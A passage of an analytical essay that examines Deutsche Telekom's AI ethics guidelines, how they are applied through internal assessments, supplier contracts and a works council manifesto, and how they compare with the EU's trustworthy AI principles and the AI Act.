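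The two versions also differ on what Telekom may then do with the data. The English limits their use to "appropriate" cases and the German to *erlaubte*, or permitted, ones. If "appropriate" means more than "lawful", the English makes the stronger promise. For example, Telekom might infer from a customer's calls that she is getting divorced and advertise a single-person tariff to her. It is doubtful that this would be lawful, but if it were, it would still break the English guideline and perhaps not the German one. The English also commits Telekom to "obstruct external access", which taken literally would shut out every supplier, while the German refers only to unauthorised access.

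Guideline 5 does add an emphasis on knowing who can see what. Telekom promises a "full overview" of how it uses customer data and who has access to which kind. It needs this knowledge to protect the data, but the knowledge isn't enough. In September 2026 BigBrotherAwards (2026) gave Telekom a "preventive" award for its plan to merge with its American subsidiary T-Mobile US, arguing that the deal could, depending on the details, be a gift to a US intelligence agency. The award concerns a corporate plan rather than an AI product, and the feared harm hasn't happened. But it shows a gap in the guideline, since Telekom could know exactly which data an authority can access and still be unable to refuse that access.

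The clearest additions in 2018 were the rule that data use should benefit customers, the disclosure of AI, and the aim of preventing black boxes. Disclosure is now less distinctive, because the EU's AI Act has required it in certain cases since August 2026.

### Black boxes

Guideline 6 starts from "privacy and security by design", which means that developers build protection into a system from the beginning. Telekom also examines opportunities, risks and emergencies. It then takes "great care in the initial algorithm of our own AI solutions" to prevent black boxes and keep systems from unintentionally harming users.

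A programmer can write down a neural network's learning procedure fairly briefly, and other programmers can follow every line. The system becomes opaque during training, which sets millions or billions of internal values. Nobody chose those values individually, and reading them doesn't reveal what the system has learned.

Telekom can still avoid a black box by choosing a simpler kind of system at the start. A decision tree for fault reports might check whether the router's light is red and then whether the neighbours have lost their connection too. An engineer can trace any result back through those checks. But Telekom now wants systems that can hold a conversation, which a decision tree can't do.

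Researchers can't yet fully explain how a large language model behaves, though they can connect some patterns inside it with recognisable concepts and trace parts of how it reaches particular answers. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this, because the reply is more generated text and may not match the process that produced the first answer. Wisselink, the product manager at T-Systems, conceded in October 2025 that many AI models are black boxes and that explaining deep learning, the training of large neural networks, "remains a challenge to this day". He manages AI products for a company that sells them, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. He calls the guidelines exemplary in the same article. His one-line summary of guideline 6 mentions only the review of input data, not black boxes.

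Telekom hasn't necessarily broken the guideline, because "great care" is a promise of effort and "our own AI solutions" can exclude models that it buys. But that exclusion now covers a great deal, since by July 2026 the company's partnership with OpenAI had moved from pilot to production in live calls and customer care (de Looper, 2026, *Deutsche Telekom scales OpenAI across its network*). Guideline 6 therefore either doesn't cover the least understood part of the systems that customers talk to, or sets an aim that Telekom can't currently achieve.

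Documentation is more realistic, because Telekom can record which version of a model it used, what data the model received, what the model answered and what happened next. The September 2026 briefing says that without logs, a user can hardly tell whether an agent consulted the right source. Logs don't explain why a model gave one answer rather than another, but for a customer disputing a charge, it may be enough to find that the system looked up the wrong contract.

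The remaining item in guideline 6, "fair", appears only in the English version. The German sentence lists transparent, possible to follow and fully documented. The introduction includes something similar in both languages, calling for algorithms to be free of bias and tested beforehand. It also calls for algorithms to be "flawless" (*fehlerfrei*, or error-free, in the German), a standard that no system trained on examples will meet. A usable fairness rule would specify which people to compare and how large a difference in their results Telekom would accept.

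### The Magenta assistant under all four guidelines

Mackert presented the Magenta voice assistant as deeply influenced by the guidelines. By her account in Ethisphere, privacy concerns led the designers to make the smart speaker's lights change colour while someone was using it, and the team corrected the assistant's weaker response to women's and children's voices before release. This is the company's own account and includes no error rates or outside test, so it is evidence of what the team worked on but not of how well the correction worked.

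The correction fits guideline 3 well. A speaker that does not respond to half the family is a poor product, and fixing the fault helps both customers and sales. The case is easier than the tariff example because Telekom had no reason to want the fault.

The smart speaker's light is easy to misclassify under guideline 4. It mainly shows people in the room that the device is active and handling their speech. It does little to disclose an AI, because hardly anyone mistakes a smart speaker for a person. The light also can't show where a recording goes or how long Telekom keeps it. To find that out, people need a document such as Telekom Deutschland's privacy notice for the Hallo Magenta app, which a guest is unlikely to have read.

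Guidelines 5 and 6 conflict here. If the remedy was more recordings of children, Telekom needed data that the GDPR protects with particular care. In a talk about Hallo Magenta, Störrle (2022) said that deep learning generally needs large amounts of labelled data and that "the only meaningful data is your data". Ordinary software can be tested with invented customers, but a speech system has to learn from real voices. Störrle maintained that the project had shown that a company can have both AI and privacy. One way to do this would be to record paid volunteers who consent, though they may not sound much like children at home, who may be tired or shouting across a room.

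The episode also shows that testing an AI system for fairness doesn't require understanding its inner workings. To discover that Magenta responded better to men, the team only needed to play it different voices and count the mistakes. Telekom can test a language model bought from another company in the same way. Fairness is therefore a more achievable promise than preventing black boxes, which makes the omission of fairness from the German sentence more regrettable.

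### An assistant inside the phone call

The same guidelines are harder to apply to Telekom's more recent Magenta AI Call Assistant, because a telephone call involves two people. *Deutsche Telekom reimagines phone calls with AI embedded in the network* (Fulde, 2026) announced the assistant in March 2026. It translates, summarises and answers questions during a call, and it runs in the network, so callers need no app or special device. By September, Deutsche Telekom (2026) described a related service that writes notes after mobile calls, lists what the speakers agreed to do and creates calendar entries.

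heise online's *Telekom and ElevenLabs* doubted that the public would welcome the assistant and recalled the protests when WhatsApp added Meta's AI. In WhatsApp, the report notes, a chat partner can at least block the AI from joining. Telekom's assurances, as Fulde gives them, are that customers must opt in, that everyone on the call receives a notification when the assistant is active, and that without activation nobody stores or analyses the conversation. The note-taking service uses an audible announcement.

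Notifying everyone on the call goes further than guideline 4 requires, since the guideline protects "our customers" and the person at the other end may use a different network. But notifying people isn't the same as getting their consent. Someone who has waited twenty minutes to speak to her landlord and then hears that an AI is taking notes can object or hang up, and neither is a good option. Guideline 3 doesn't help her either, because it requires a useful purpose for Telekom's customers, and the customer here is the landlord.

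The assurance about activation needs more explanation. Customers start the assistant by saying "Hey Magenta". A smart speaker can listen for such a phrase on the device, but a service that works with any phone and no app presumably has to check the call's audio in the network. This may be harmless if the software looks only for the phrase and immediately discards everything else. But Fulde's announcement doesn't describe the mechanism, and "no conversation content is stored or analyzed" is hard to reconcile with software that has to recognise two spoken words. For the note-taking service, customers can dial #24 instead. If Telekom made that the only way to start the service, the software wouldn't need to listen for a phrase.

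## What "self-binding" has meant in practice

Telekom made the commitments in its guidelines only to itself, so it can also release itself from them. Their strength therefore depends on the measures the company has added to support them since 2018, and it has added more for its suppliers and employees than for its customers.

### Whom the guidelines bind

Deutsche Telekom ranks its AI guidelines "on the same level as our Code of Conduct", the basic rules of behaviour for its staff. The *Code of Conduct* requires leaders to set an example and make sure that employees know and understand those rules. An employee in Germany who breaks company rules can get a formal warning or, in a serious case, lose the job, so equal rank would give the guidelines some force. But the company can only enforce a guideline this way if the guideline describes a definite act. A product manager who removes the label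 from a chatbot so that customers take it for a person has plainly broken guideline 4, but it is hard to imagine anyone getting a warning for not putting customers first.

The status of the guide to applying the guidelines is less clear. Deutsche Telekom's *What this means for our employees* describes it as "voluntary", while the company's *CDR-Kodex Maßnahmenbericht* (2023), a report for a government-backed initiative on companies' digital responsibility, describes it as *selbstverpflichtend*, or self-binding. "Voluntary" may be a translation of that word, but it's a poor one, because employees are free to ignore a voluntary guide.

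An optional guide could still make sense if the guidelines themselves fixed what a team has to achieve, because a team that knew a better method could then use it. But the guidelines are so general that developers can't judge from them alone how much is enough. One team can run a proper bias test while another glances through the data, and both can claim to have followed guideline 7.

Deutsche Telekom's *KI Manifest* of October 2022 suggests that the ethics guidelines rank below the Code of Conduct. It lists them among the rules that apply to AI systems, but says they have *Leitliniencharakter*, the character of guidelines. It doesn't say this of the data protection policy or the works agreement on IT systems. The claim about the Code of Conduct comes from a page that also mentions a September 2024 event, so the guidelines may have risen in rank since the manifesto.

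The guidelines don't cover the whole group in the same way. The Croatian subsidiary HT Group adopted them and set up online training for its employees and business partners. T-Mobile US, by far the group's largest business, has its own Responsible AI Policy, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Corporate Responsibility Report 2025*. American customers therefore can't assume the nine promises apply to them.

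### An ethics check inside the privacy check

According to Ethisphere, Mackert used existing processes to avoid the friction of a new committee. These were a product and innovation board and the Privacy and Security Assessment (PSA), Telekom's internal review of its systems' data protection and security. Projects could eventually earn an internal seal of approval, and many new product teams started to aim for it.

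Deutsche Telekom's *Privacy and Security Assessment* explains that the PSA begins by sorting projects by how much they matter for security. The next step is to identify the applicable requirements, which the project must then implement and document. If a requirement remains unmet, the first consequence is an automatic risk assessment rather than a refusal, and an action plan follows if necessary. This is a reasonable way to deal with outdated encryption, which an engineer can replace by an agreed date. It is less suited to software that works as designed but always recommends the more expensive tariff.

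In 2022 Telekom founded a Digital Ethics team within Law & Integrity, partly to prepare for the EU's coming AI law. By July 2023 it had supplemented the PSA with the Digital Ethics Assessment, which reviews AI systems against the guidelines. The company summarised the assessment as enforcing documentation, responsibilities and the avoidance of discrimination. A reviewer can check much of this from a project's files. The summary did not mention benefit to customers or the disclosure of AI, though it may have been incomplete.

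According to Wisselink, by October 2025 all of Telekom's AI systems had to undergo the assessment, and the company kept a central record of every AI use and model. That record may be the most useful part of the process, because a company can't apply rules to systems it doesn't know it has.

Deutsche Telekom now also has a technical and a regulatory "steering authority" for AI, similar to the committees Mackert had avoided. The company doesn't specify which authority can turn a project down.

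### Suppliers have to sign

Telekom has turned parts of the guidelines into a contract, but one that binds its suppliers. In July 2020 Mackert and Rainer Hoff, who spoke for procurement, announced that AI principles now applied to suppliers too. Hoff explained in Deutsche Telekom's *What do ethical principles have to do with artificial intelligence (AI)?* that new suppliers had to comply to prequalify. The rule was already in Deutsche Telekom's *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2019).

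The AI clause has hardly changed since 2019. Suppliers must document their algorithms clearly and disclose them to Telekom if required. They must define who is responsible for each AI system and function, and the responsible user must be able to trigger an "emergency stop" at any time. Their systems must be transparent to users, must not discriminate, and must guarantee barrier-free access.

The penalty for suppliers has become tougher. The 2019 code mentioned termination only in its section on corruption. Under Deutsche Telekom's *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2024), a material breach of any principle, including those on AI, may give Telekom the right to end the contract. Telekom can also inspect a supplier's premises, demand an improvement plan and suspend the business relationship. But suppliers, who once had to bind their subcontractors to the code, now need only make "reasonable efforts"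 to do so.

Deutsche Telekom reports 166 supplier audits in 2025, up from 150 the year before, and says suppliers had completed 95 percent of their corrective measures by the end of 2025. These figures concern social and environmental criteria, so they are not evidence that anyone examined a supplier's algorithm. It would be more useful to know whether Google or OpenAI accepted the duty to disclose algorithms, which a small chatbot maker is in no position to refuse.

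A customer who suspects a supplier's chatbot of treating her unfairly can't rely on these contract terms, because she isn't a party to the contract. Telekom also demands more from suppliers than it promises her. Suppliers must not discriminate and must guarantee barrier-free access, but the nine guidelines contain no equally plain commitment to either.

### What employees gained from the AI manifesto

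Like the booklet, the manifesto doesn't protect jobs, but it does limit what AI may do to the people who hold them:

- Only people may make personnel decisions that have legal effects on employees or affect them to a similar degree.
- Employees affected by a system's conclusions about them can demand a review.
- Telekom will not use AI to analyse, influence or steer employees' emotions or mental state, or to ascribe character traits to them.
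- It will not use AI to find out their political opinions, beliefs, union membership or sexual orientation.

The manifesto's rules are much firmer than the nine guidelines. If software ranks candidates for a promotion, for example, Guideline 8 requires only that people and the machine cooperate in some way, while the manifesto requires a person to make the decision and allows rejected candidates to ask for a review. How much this helps them depends on the manager, who could approve the software's ranking every time without looking at it.

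Deutsche Telekom and the works council also agreed on ways to oversee AI systems. The PSA is compulsory for these systems. Works councils can demand extra monitoring if there are signs that a system has malfunctioned or is being misused, and the Group Works Council can commission an outside expert. Whistleblowers can report misuse without consequences for their employment. A joint committee, with four members from each side, can issue only recommendations on systems that carry a high risk for employees. Each side has to vote as a block, so the committee can deadlock.

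The manifesto's legal force is uncertain. It refers to itself as an agreement, but describes its contents as "first principles" from which the two sides want to develop an annex to the works agreement on IT systems. Under German law, a works agreement applies directly to employees, so an employee could rely on such an annex with more confidence than on the manifesto.

Employees probably did better than customers because the works council had bargaining power. No comparable body negotiates for Telekom's customers. German law gives the works council a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so Telekom needed its agreement for many AI systems anyway.

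### "Almost all" of the EU's principles

Wisselink claims that Telekom had implemented "almost all" of the European Commission's principles for trustworthy AI in its guidelines "back in 2018". The dates don't allow this to be literally true. An expert group appointed by the Commission published a draft of the principles in December 2018 and the final version in April 2019, months after Telekom's guidelines. The claim can only mean that the two texts overlap. The final version has seven requirements:

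| EU requirement | Closest match in Telekom's guidelines | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 1, 7 and 8 | No decision reserved for a person |
| Technical robustness and safety | 2, 5 and 6 | No workable standard of accuracy |
| Privacy and data governance | 3, 5 and 7 | Small |
| Transparency | 4 and 6 | No explanation owed to the person affected |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 7, on biased data, and "fair" in the English version of 6 | Equal access, and involving the people affected |
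| Societal and environmental well-being | 9, on education | The environment |
| Accountability | 1 | Outside audits and redress |

Telekom's text addresses each of the seven requirements at least in part, so "almost all" is fair as a count of headings. But it overstates how much of the requirements' content the text covers.

The environment is the clearest omission. None of the nine guidelines deals with the electricity that AI systems use or the emissions they cause, so a developer could choose a huge model where a small one would do without breaking any of them. Guideline 2 arguably covers the subject through the company's values, but a reader would have to know those values already. Telekom does act on the environment outside the guidelines. It reports that it has cut emissions from its own operations by more than 94 percent since 2017 and that it considered energy use from the outset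 when it built an AI data centre in Munich.

Non-discrimination is harder to judge. Telekom promises to remove data that would bias a system, which addresses one cause of discrimination. But by Wisselink's own summary, the EU requirement also means equal access and the involvement of everyone affected throughout the process, and the guidelines include neither. The subject was already known in early 2018, since Microsoft's principles included fairness and inclusiveness. Telekom's later procedures are better than the guidelines on this point because both the Digital Ethics Assessment and the supplier code cover discrimination.

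### What the AI Act has turned into law

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its duties fall on providers, which develop an AI system or put their name on it, and on deployers, which use one in their work. Telekom can be either, depending on the system.

The first rules of the EU AI Act have applied since 2 February 2025. They ban systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Telekom's manifesto had ruled this out more than two years earlier. The rules also require providers and deployers to make sure their staff know enough about AI, which covers the part of guideline 9 that concerns employees. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed weakening this duty. Telekom has its own reasons to keep training people, and it recorded 52,000 participations in AI sessions run by its own experts in 2025.

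Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models, such as Google and OpenAI, have had to give technical information to the businesses that build on them. This makes it easier for Telekom to document a system it has bought, as guideline 6 requires, though Telekom still can't see how the underlying model produces its outputs.

The main promise of guideline 4 became law on 2 August 2026. Providers must design AI systems that talk to people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The law protects anyone who uses such a system, not just the customers covered by guideline 4. Violations can lead to a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a group of Telekom's size, the percentage is higher.

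The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or serve as safety components in critical digital infrastructure. These duties go further than Telekom's guidelines in several places where the guidelines are weak. The people who supervise such a system need the competence and authority to do so, which guideline 1 doesn't require. They must also be able to stop it in a safe state, which takes more than a kill switch. In most high-risk areas, a person seriously affected by a decision can demand an explanation of the system's part in it. The 2024 text set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit checks, so the original date may no longer apply.

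An ordinary customer service chatbot isn't a high-risk system under the Act, so Telekom's promise that it can be stopped at any time is still voluntary. Guideline 3 is also entirely voluntary, because the Act doesn't require a company's AI to benefit its customers.

### What outsiders can see and do

Company principles for AI have a poor reputation among scholars. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, compared AI development with medicine. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have long-standing professional norms, use tested methods for applying principles to cases, and answer to bodies that can punish them. Mittelstadt argued that AI developers lack all of this, so agreement on high-level principles may change little.

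His paper is about AI principles in general, and Telekom partly answers it with the Digital Ethics Assessment, a method for applying principles to cases. But Detecon, a consultancy within the group that helped to create Telekom's ethics framework, concedes that turning guidelines into procedures "remains challenging". The criticism about accountability is harder to answer. Telekom presents each guideline as "a statement and a promise", in HT Group's wording, but a complaint about a broken guideline goes to the company that made the promise rather than to an outside body of the kind that hears patients' complaints about doctors.

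Outsiders can complain through Telekom's whistleblower portal, TellMe, which accepts reports from anyone, anonymously if they wish, about violations of the law or of internal rules. A breach of the guidelines should count if they rank with the Code of Conduct. But consumer reports that concern human rights, which include freedom from discrimination, are "not systematically recorded", according to Deutsche Telekom's *ESRS S4*, the consumer chapter of its audited sustainability statement for 2025. The company says it will therefore take no remedial action in this area. It forwards complaints to its experts where necessary, but if a hundred customers separately reported that a voice system failed to understand their accent, Telekom might not notice the pattern.

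The law on misleading advertising may offer another route. Under EU rules, breaking a code of conduct that a company publicly claims to follow can count as misleading consumers, provided that the commitment is firm and verifiable. It is doubtful whether a code that one company wrote for itself qualifies, but the general ban on misleading statements applies anyway. A consumer association could probably bring a complaint about a chatbot that the company had not disclosed, but it would not succeed with one about the promise to enrich customers' lives.

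Independent auditors examine Telekom's compliance system, including at twelve foreign subsidiaries in 2025, but they focus on corruption. The trade magazine Pipeline mentions an independent auditor's report in connection with Telekom's Conversational AI Suite, a product for business customers. The standard Pipeline describes is a catalogue of criteria from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, not the nine guidelines.

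Telekom's accounts of the Digital Ethics Assessment include no audit results, rejected projects or sanctions. Telekom has described how it corrected the Magenta assistant, but a company can choose which faults to make public. Neither Wisselink nor the 2023 report gives the number of systems that Telekom has assessed, changed or stopped. If every system passed, an outsider could not tell whether the developers had been careful or the reviewers lenient.
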